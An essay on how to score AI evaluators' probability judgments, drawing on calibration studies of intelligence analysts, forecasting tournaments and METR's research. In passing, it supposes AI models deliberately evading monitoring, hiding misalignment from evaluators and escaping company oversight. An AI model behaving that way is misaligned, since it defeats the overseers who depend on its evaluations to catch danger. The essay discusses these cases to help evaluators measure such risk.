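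Numbers would remove this ambiguity, but they would be pointless if human judgment were too crude to support them. Friedman and colleagues tested whether it is, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

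The researchers scored the original percentages, then replaced each with the midpoint of its verbal category and scored it again. With three categories, for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. With two categories, every forecast became either 25% or 75%. The two-category version is roughly as precise as an analyst who writes only "we assess" or "we judge", which implies that something is more likely than not.

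They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times higher. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average score.

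| Forecasters | Seven terms on the official US scale | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good that a small absolute change is a large percentage change. Some questions also raised the averages. On the median question, superforecasters lost 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

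Most forecasters lost almost no accuracy when limited to a seven-term scale. The study gives evaluators a good reason to avoid vague verbs and three-level ratings, but hardly any reason to avoid seven well-defined terms. It does favor words in one respect, because it assumes that readers know exactly where each category begins and ends, whereas Kent's colleagues disagreed about the boundaries of a phrase they had approved themselves.

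The results for very high and very low probabilities matter most for AI, because evaluators usually put catastrophic risks near zero. When Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into seven equal parts and looked only at forecasts below 15% or above 85%, rounding made superforecasters' scores 32% worse on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, rounding improved the median by 0.5%, or by 7.5% with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Rounding helped because many people's extreme numbers were too extreme. Only a record of scored claims can show whether an evaluator who writes "0.5%" instead of "very low" is adding information or error.

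The study also has limits as a guide to AI risk. All the questions were about future events, and volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Evaluators often have to judge whether a model already has a flaw that may stay hidden for years. The researchers also rounded the forecasts themselves, so the study did not compare people who wrote words with people who wrote numbers.

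### False precision

On ordinary political questions, forecasters' finer distinctions between probabilities carried information in the tournament. That is a fairly good answer to Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook Friedman and colleagues quote. He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and many intelligence writers think numbers make guesses look more rigorous than they are.

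Unprecedented risks are harder to estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against using such numbers in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past cases or theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of very rare events.

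Suppose one evaluator thinks each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. If the models are independent, the probability that a hundred in a row cause no catastrophe is 37% if the first evaluator is right and 90% if the second is. Even a hundred models without a catastrophe would therefore favor the lower estimate by less than 2.5 to 1, although the estimates differ tenfold.

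So evaluators cannot show that they are well calibrated about catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. But replacing the number with "low" would leave the judgment just as subjective and hide the disagreement between someone who means 1% and someone who means 0.01%, while companies and governments still acted on the word. It is more honest for an evaluator to give a broad range, such as 0.1% to 3%, and make clear that it is an opinion than to give a single figure or say "low". The objection that numbers give false precision is much weaker for claims that can be checked against outcomes.

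### When nobody may ever see the event

A judgment about catastrophe usually implies claims about events that people are more likely to observe, and an evaluator can score those claims instead. The table rewrites three of METR's judgments this way, using invented events, rules and probabilities.

| METR's judgment | Event | Deadline | Probability | Rule, and who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
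| Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | The model completes at least two of ten projects that would each take a specialist a month | Six months after the review | 3% | Specialists whom neither company nor evaluator chose compare the results with human work, without knowing which is which |
| Low risk from misalignment in the July models | A recheck of stored records finds that a July model deliberately evaded monitoring and nobody noticed at the time | July 31, 2027 | 15% | An outside team reads a random sample. Two reviewers must agree. Void if over a tenth of the records are missing |
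| Plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold | A panel finds that AI was at least doubling Anthropic's rate of AI progress by July 15, 2026 | June 30, 2027 | 35% | Three outsiders with full access decide by majority |

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 largely because the model seemed unable to do the research. A later test showing that it could would undermine that reason.

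The misalignment claim depends on an incident review, in which people look back through records with better tools than they had at the time and can overturn earlier judgments. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. It then raised its earlier assessment of the risk that models would help people make known chemical and biological weapons. If an evaluator had given a probability that such a gap would be found within a year, that forecast could have been scored.

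Anthropic's own standard for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance, so the claim about the threshold refers to a definite event. Choosing who resolves the claim is harder. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Someone using only public material probably could not settle the question. Three people with full access might also disagree, so the rule has to specify in advance what happens if they cannot reach a majority.

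Evaluators can also check a finding against more capable successor models. Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the July models posed little risk mainly because their abilities were limited. If so, the risk should rise as models improve, provided that safeguards and alignment training stay much the same. METR could state the probability that the next review will find more serious attempts to evade oversight if the next model passes a stated capability test.

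### What nearer claims leave out

Scoring nearer claims tests only part of the original judgment. Let *C* be a catastrophe and *N* the nearer event, such as the discovery that a model had evaded monitoring. Then

*P(C) = P(N) × P(C if N) + P(not N) × P(C if not N)*

Suppose an evaluator gives *N* a 5% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if *N* happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then about 0.6%. If scoring many similar claims showed that events like *N* happen 20% of the time, the overall risk would be about 2.1%, so the evaluator would have understated it by a factor of about 3.5. But no score would test the 10% or the 0.1%. An evaluator could predict tests and incident reviews well and still badly misjudge how often a hidden flaw leads to disaster.

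Writing those two figures down is still worthwhile because it commits the evaluator in advance to raising its estimate to 10% if reviewers find that a model evaded monitoring. The evaluator will then find it harder to explain the discovery away.

If the evidence is published, outsiders can also criticize the untested link between a failed test and a catastrophe without waiting for an outcome that may never come. Cotra writes that AI companies' current safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing evidence about concrete hypotheses and publish as much of it as they can, so that others can check the evaluators' work.

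A model that hides its misalignment during the original evaluation may also hide it during the later test, in which case the evaluator would get a good score for a false judgment. Later tests are more informative if they use different methods from the original evaluation, such as examining the model's internal workings instead of its behavior.

Warnings can also prevent the events they predict. If an evaluator gives a 60% chance that agents will escape a company's monitoring, and the company responds by fixing the monitoring, the evaluator may score worse because the company acted on the warning. The evaluator can avoid this penalty by making the claim conditional, for instance on the company leaving its monitoring unchanged, and leaving it unscored if the condition isn't met. But the most useful warnings would then be the most likely to go unscored.

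### Choosing claims that are too easy

Evaluators who know they will be scored have a reason to choose claims they can hardly get wrong. For example, a 99% forecast that a chatbot will not take over a power station next week would get an excellent Brier score but show almost nothing about the evaluator's judgment.

The simplest defense against easy claims is to let other people write some of the claims. In the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, the sponsoring agency, not the forecasters, chose the questions. Critics, developers and governments could do the same for AI evaluators. For each published verdict, the evaluator could also write at least one claim that, if false, would lead it to change the verdict. A scorekeeper can also detect easy claims by comparing the evaluator's score with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting that nothing will happen. If the rule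 scores just as well, the evaluator has shown no skill.

It is harder to stop honest evaluators from favoring events that are easy to define. The tournament's sponsor had to choose questions precise enough for judges to resolve, and researchers who score intelligence reports have to leave out forecasts that are too vague. A claim about a model's score on a fixed set of tasks is far easier to resolve than a claim about whether the model is hiding its intentions, so an evaluator's record could fill up with claims about task scores even if its most important verdicts were about hidden intentions. The evaluator could at least publish a list of the verdicts for which it could find no scoreable claim, so that readers know what its record doesn't cover.

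## Scoring a record of judgments, as intelligence analysts have been scored

Once outsiders have determined whether enough of an evaluator's claims were right, anyone can score its record. Intelligence analysis is the closest precedent, because analysts also judge secretive organizations from incomplete evidence, and governments act on their judgments. Researchers have scored tens of thousands of judgments by intelligence analysts and other security officials. They found that Canadian analysts were too cautious, while officials from more than forty countries were badly overconfident.

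### The three parts of a Brier score

Two evaluators can get the same Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, for different reasons, so statisticians split it into three parts. Suppose an evaluator has this invented record of 100 claims about AI models:

| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Share true | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 8.5 |
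| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 3.4 |
| All | 100 | 59 | 59% | 19.4 |

The squared errors add up to 19.4, so the Brier score is 0.194. It splits as follows:

*Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error*

*0.194 = 0.242 − 0.055 + 0.007*

Outcome variance depends only on the share of claims that came true, *ō*. It equals *ō(1 − ō)*, which here is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. Someone who gave every claim a 59% chance would get this same score. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the claims come true, and it shrinks as the share approaches 0 or 1. Raw Brier scores from different sets of claims are therefore hard to compare. If only 5% of claims came true, a person who knew nothing about any particular model but said 5% every time would score 0.048, far better than this evaluator.

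For discrimination, a scorekeeper groups the claims by stated probability and compares each group's share of true claims, *ōₖ*, with the overall share. With *nₖ* claims in each group and *N* in total, the formula is

*discrimination = (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²*

The claims judged 90% likely came true 21 points more often than average, and those judged 10% likely came true 39 points less often, which gives 0.055 overall. The Brier score formula subtracts this part because a larger value is better. An evaluator who perfectly separated true claims from false ones would have reached 0.242, so this one achieved 23% of the maximum.

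Calibration error uses the gap between each group's stated probability, *fₖ*, and its share of true claims:

*calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²*

The gap is 10 points in the top and bottom groups and zero in the middle one. Squaring the gaps and averaging them gives 0.007. The square root of that, about 8 percentage points, is a typical gap between what the evaluator said and what happened. Squaring removes the direction of the error, so the evaluator has to look at each group to find it. Both gaps show overconfidence, since the claims at 90% and 10% should have been closer to 50%.

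If the evaluator had said 80% and 20% instead, its calibration would have been perfect and its score 0.187. That is a small improvement, and better tests that sharpened its discrimination could improve the score far more. But the miscalibration would matter a good deal to a government that relied on the fifty claims at 90%, because it would have expected five of them to fail when ten did.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

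Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts assigned probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, using a nine-step scale from 0/10 to 10/10. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The finished reports left out the numbers, but analysts used them as a reminder of what their words were supposed to mean, according to the magazine Policy Options.

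The reports contained 3,881 judgments. A quarter of them explained events instead of predicting them, and another 15% were conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, 1,943 had numbers. In the others, analysts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into numbers.

Two experts from outside the division then established what had happened. Each took a different set of forecasts, except for fifty that both examined, and they agreed on 90% of those fifty. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes set those aside, along with 48 others that came from teams or lacked some data, and scored the remaining 1,514.

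The analysts put 94% of these on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, which splits into 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016. Their discrimination was therefore 76% of the maximum, compared with 23% in the invented record. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones.

The analysts' calibration error was larger than the invented evaluator's, at 0.016 against 0.007, and came mainly from underconfidence. On average, their confidence in the outcome they favored fell 7.6 points short of how often they were right, which implies they were about 86% confident and right 94% of the time. The shortfall was larger on harder questions (a median of 10.6 points, against 4.4 on easier ones) and on questions that mattered more for policy (7.1 points against 4.4). Because the bias ran in one direction, Mandel and Barnes could remove most of the calibration error by making every forecast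 more extreme.

Leaving out ambiguous forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so the researchers checked. When they added these forecasts back with partial outcomes of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they instead added the vaguely worded forecasts and treated each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. The first check is slightly lenient, because a partial outcome is never as far from a confident forecast as a complete miss is. But even if every ambiguous forecast had scored 0.25, the same as a constant answer of 50%, the overall score would have been about 0.11.

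Other studies of Canadian intelligence forecasts also found underconfidence. Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014), in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found it in a set of 1,422 forecasts that included some from interdepartmental committee reports. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, studied forecasts made in words by translating terms such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were very good, but the analysts were still underconfident. The researchers could code only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts because the language of the others was too imprecise.

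Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of this research and reanalyzed the data. They found that the analysts were underconfident whether or not they had assigned numbers, and that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the verbal terms. Mandel took part in all these studies and some of them share data, so they are better regarded as one long investigation of one country's analysts than as several independent confirmations.

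### Two thousand overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite bias in a much larger group of 1,894 military and civilian officials, surveyed at four defense colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgments in all.

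Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups surveyed were overconfident.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the value of that knowledge. The penalty for miscalibration grows with the square of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a 33-point gap at 90% adds about eleven times as much to the penalty as the invented evaluator's 10-point gap. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been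 less certain about every answer.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they had in front of them. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions worded in both ways, they added up to 110%. If AI evaluators have the same tendency, they would overstate a model's danger when asked how likely it is to be dangerous, and its safety when asked how likely it is to be safe. An evaluator could guard against this by choosing at random which way to word each claim.

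These were quick answers, though, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition, not of the judgments officials would reach at work. Most of the questions also concerned present facts instead of future events, but that probably doesn't explain the overconfidence, which was even greater on the 2,546 answers that were forecasts. Expressing confidence in numbers didn't cause the overconfidence either, since 32% of the statements that officials called "almost certain" in words were false.

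### Analysts' reports and a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, examined judgments that had gone through a full review. They took 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports, each of which expressed the consensus of analysts from several agencies. They compared these with forecasts from a prediction market, where participants buy and sell shares in possible events and the price serves as the group's probability estimate. The market ran inside the intelligence agencies and used points instead of money. Since the reports gave no numerical probabilities, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied.

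On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome and the reports' were 0.416 away. Neither was well calibrated.

| Probability | Reports: events that happened | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Some of these groups are too small to support much of a conclusion, such as the five forecasts near 90%. Overall, though, both the reports and the market clearly overestimated how often events would happen. Only 18 of the 99 did. A simple rule of always answering 0% would have scored better than either, with an average error of about 0.18, but it would have been useless to people who needed warning of those 18 events.

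In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected that the study may have measured the five readers more than the reports. The readers had made their own forecasts before opening each report, and these correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they attributed to it. Some correlation is unavoidable because both sets of numbers concern the same events. The Brier scores are stronger evidence. The readers' initial forecasts scored 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, while the probabilities they attributed to the reports scored worse, at 0.252. The reports' poor score may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of turning their prose into numbers.

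Stastny and Lehner's data support that suspicion. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 points or more. The study is reasonable evidence of how accurate the reports were as readers understood them, but much weaker evidence of what the writers believed. Anyone who tried to score METR's "plausible" by asking readers to convert it to a number would have the same problem.

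### Why some were too cautious and others too sure

Difficulty is the most obvious explanation, since most of Friedman's officials did not know the answers to most of his questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and this is partly arithmetic. Analysts who are right 94% of the time can't be overconfident by more than six percentage points on average, whereas someone who is right little more than half the time can be overconfident by more than forty.

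Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whose team won the American forecasting tournament, suspected that the Canadian questions had been easy. In *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), they pointed out that more than half the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which is almost perfect, and that 96% were for less than a year ahead. Experts had labeled 55% of the questions "harder", but only in retrospect, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what those questions were harder than.

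Difficulty probably accounts for much of the contrast, but some evidence doesn't fit. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* also provides evidence against the idea that the analysts succeeded because their questions were easy. They did as well on the key judgments that a report highlights as on the rest, and their near-certain forecasts discriminated less well than their more tentative ones. But neither comparison measures difficulty directly, since an important question can be easy and an analyst can feel certain about a hard one.

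Review before publication might also make analysts more cautious. A Canadian analyst's forecast went to a manager, and usually to other experts and officials, while Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly. But several agencies had reviewed the American reports, which still overestimated how often events would happen. Unless the five readers badly misread those reports, review does not reliably prevent that error.

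Selection affects these comparisons in at least two ways. The Canadian analysts were specialists who wrote mostly about their own regions and had some say in which forecasts to make, and the researchers could score only the clearer ones. Friedman's officials had to answer whatever the survey asked. Selection instead favored the American prediction market, whose participants could choose their questions and when to answer them, as Mandel noted. The sensitivity checks suggest that dropping unclear forecasts did little to inflate the Canadian scores, but they can't show how the analysts would have done on questions they would never have chosen.

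Mandel and Barnes preferred accountability as an explanation. Intelligence analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical policymakers, who will remember a confident mistake. This fits the finding that analysts were more underconfident on important questions. Tetlock and Mellers agreed that accountability had probably helped.

A later experiment found analysts overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities. Kelly and Mandel expected overconfidence, because nobody would hold the analysts to account for their answers. The analysts judged statements true or false and said how sure they were, and in a separate task gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true population. Before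 any training, they were overconfident about the ranges but underconfident about the true-or-false statements, 80% of which they judged correctly.

So analysts can be underconfident even when they face neither review nor accountability, although they may have brought cautious habits from work. The same people also showed opposite biases on the same subject when the form of the question changed. AI evaluators answer both kinds of question. METR's range of 75 to 350 minutes for a model's time horizon is like the second task, and a verdict that a model poses a low risk is closer to the first. An evaluator could be overconfident about its ranges and underconfident about its verdicts, and a single combined score might hide both biases.

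Difficulty has the best support of the four explanations, and the form of the question also seems to matter. An AI evaluator could not use any of the four to work out its own bias from its circumstances. Like the Canadian analysts, it has its work reviewed and criticized, but it often judges unfamiliar systems and rarely learns whether it was right. Even one organization's accuracy can change. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. They were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures.

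### How many claims it takes

Luck could explain part of the apparent overconfidence in the invented record. Even if an evaluator were perfectly calibrated, its claims would rarely come true at exactly the stated rates. With 100 claims divided in the same way, its calibration error would average about 0.004, more than half of the 0.007 observed. The fifty claims at 90% are better evidence of overconfidence, since the chance of ten or more failing through bad luck is about 2.5%.

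But a second batch might have been less clear. If an evaluator's 90% claims come true 80% of the time, only about 56% of batches of fifty would contain ten or more failures. The evaluator needs about 85 claims at 90% to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem (80% power). The table gives approximate numbers for other cases, assuming independent claims and the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm.

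| Stated probability | Share that really comes true | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 12 |
| 90% | 80% | 85 |
| 90% | 85% | 315 |
| 99% | 98% | 980 |

A dozen claims would be enough to reveal overconfidence as large as that of Friedman's officials. Detecting smaller errors takes hundreds. The last row matters most for safety, because an evaluator who says 99% when the truth is 98% has understated the chance of failure by half. It would need nearly a thousand claims to detect that error.

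Claims about the same AI model also tend to be wrong together. If an evaluator underestimates a model's general ability, it may get ten forecasts about that model wrong for the same reason. If the errors on ten claims about one model correlate at 0.3, they count as only about 2.7 independent claims under the formula for counting independent opinions. The evaluator would then need ten claims at 90% confidence on each of more than thirty models to match 85 independent ones. METR lists only fifteen evaluations since March 2023.

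Several evaluators could pool their claims to reach these numbers sooner. Pooling would help reveal a bias they all share, but it could hide biases that only some of them have. If one evaluator's 90% claims came true 80% of the time and another's came true every time, an equal mixture of the two would look perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score also barely penalizes large relative errors in very low probabilities. If an evaluator says 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, the tenfold error adds an average of only 0.00008 to its score. Saying 50% when the true chance is 59% adds a hundred times as much. A logarithmic score would treat the two errors as almost equally serious, with average penalties of 0.014 and 0.016, so it suits claims about rare dangers better. The Brier score also gives false alarms and missed warnings equal weight, although, as Tetlock and Mellers observed, analysts whose only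 error was missing World War III should not expect praise.

No scoring formula can make up for a shortage of events. If something has never gone wrong in *n* independent cases, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. This comes from solving *(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05* for the failure rate *p*. UK AISI has tested more than 30 models. If an institute had judged 30 models safe and none had caused serious harm, the record would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 models, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000.

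## Checking past judgments about AI against what happened

Evaluators have published too few checkable claims for anyone to score them as Mandel and Barnes scored intelligence analysts, but forecasters have published many more. Since 2022, several groups have made numerical forecasts of how fast AI would improve and what effects it would have, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Few of these forecasters test AI models for a living, but they use much the same evidence as evaluators.

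### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, who had earned that name by forecasting world politics. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 were about tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the progress that occurred.

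| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster general progress would raise all four results, so four surprises in the same direction are not independent evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal that of the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The superforecasters were therefore badly surprised however closely the outcomes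 were linked, while the experts may just have been unlucky.

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Their skepticism was specific to AI, so a forecaster's record on other subjects would not have revealed the error.

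Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did not beat the trend rule either. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, evaluators who forecast AI progress should at least publish the forecast they would get by extending the trend.

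The institute also examined whether people with better short-run scores held different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. With only 38 questions, each person's accuracy is hard to measure, so the institute could have missed a modest link. Still, the result doesn't support using short-run scores to decide whose judgment of catastrophic risk to trust.

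### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
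| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

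The respondents did much better at forecasting results on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) than the 2022 participants had. But they had a shorter period to forecast, and they were an unusual group, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines could outperform human workers at every task. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't show that expecting rapid progress made people more accurate.

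The respondents' worst benchmark error was on Cybench. Some thought companies would hesitate to report high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny. Others judged the test to be hard without extrapolating from earlier results.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of an increase for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about the respondents' calibration. OpenAI also determined the outcomes by rating its own models, and it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts about it could be scored. An evaluator that checks its forecasts against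 a developer's ratings is therefore partly forecasting the developer's behavior.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure.

### A threshold that models had already crossed

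The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) comes closer to an evaluator's work. The institute asked superforecasters and experts in biology and biosecurity how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put that risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

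Most experts expected models to do this around 2030. Models had already done it in early 2025.

These experts were wrong about existing technology, which is what evaluators have to judge. They knew biology but not what the latest models could do. They had stated in advance what they would conclude if models met the threshold, so their own figures now implied a fivefold increase in risk. Epoch AI sees the same tendency in the AI Digest survey, whose respondents doubted that models could give much help to novices trying to make such weapons.

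The result shows that the experts underestimated a capability. It is less clear whether they underestimated the danger, since answering written questions about laboratory problems is different from guiding an amateur through the work.

### The programmers who took longer with AI

The best evidence of people making the opposite mistake comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time per task by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

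The programmers, too, misjudged how AI affected their speed. They expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. Doing the work barely corrected their estimate, because none of them could compare how long the same task took with and without AI.

The trial was small, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. In August 2025, METR began a second trial to update the result, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal (METR, 2026). Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged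 others, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Those new to the study took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because it would expect the largest gains from the people and tasks that were missing. It considers a speedup likely by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how large the speedup is.

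The experts' forecasts were therefore far too high for the tools of early 2025, and nobody has an equally good measurement for later tools. Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. In a 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that gain, and the programmers in its first trial had misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points.

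### Scores from 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what happened. Averaging by category, they found that progress had run at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered these figures a worse indicator. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model was still at 80.9% at the end of the year. The AI Futures Project also concedes that its scenario, which it published before METR's trial came out, overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025.

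A METR staff member's personal forecast is harder to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had placed third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

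In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, measured on new, harder tasks than METR had used before. At face value, Cotra's January forecast was close and the March guess was far too high. But 27 hours on the new tasks may correspond to a good deal more on the old ones. The best model had a horizon of about five hours when Cotra made the forecast, and at the paper's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, that would grow to about fifty hours in a year. Unless a forecast specifies which tasks count, the same result can make it look nearly right or much too low.

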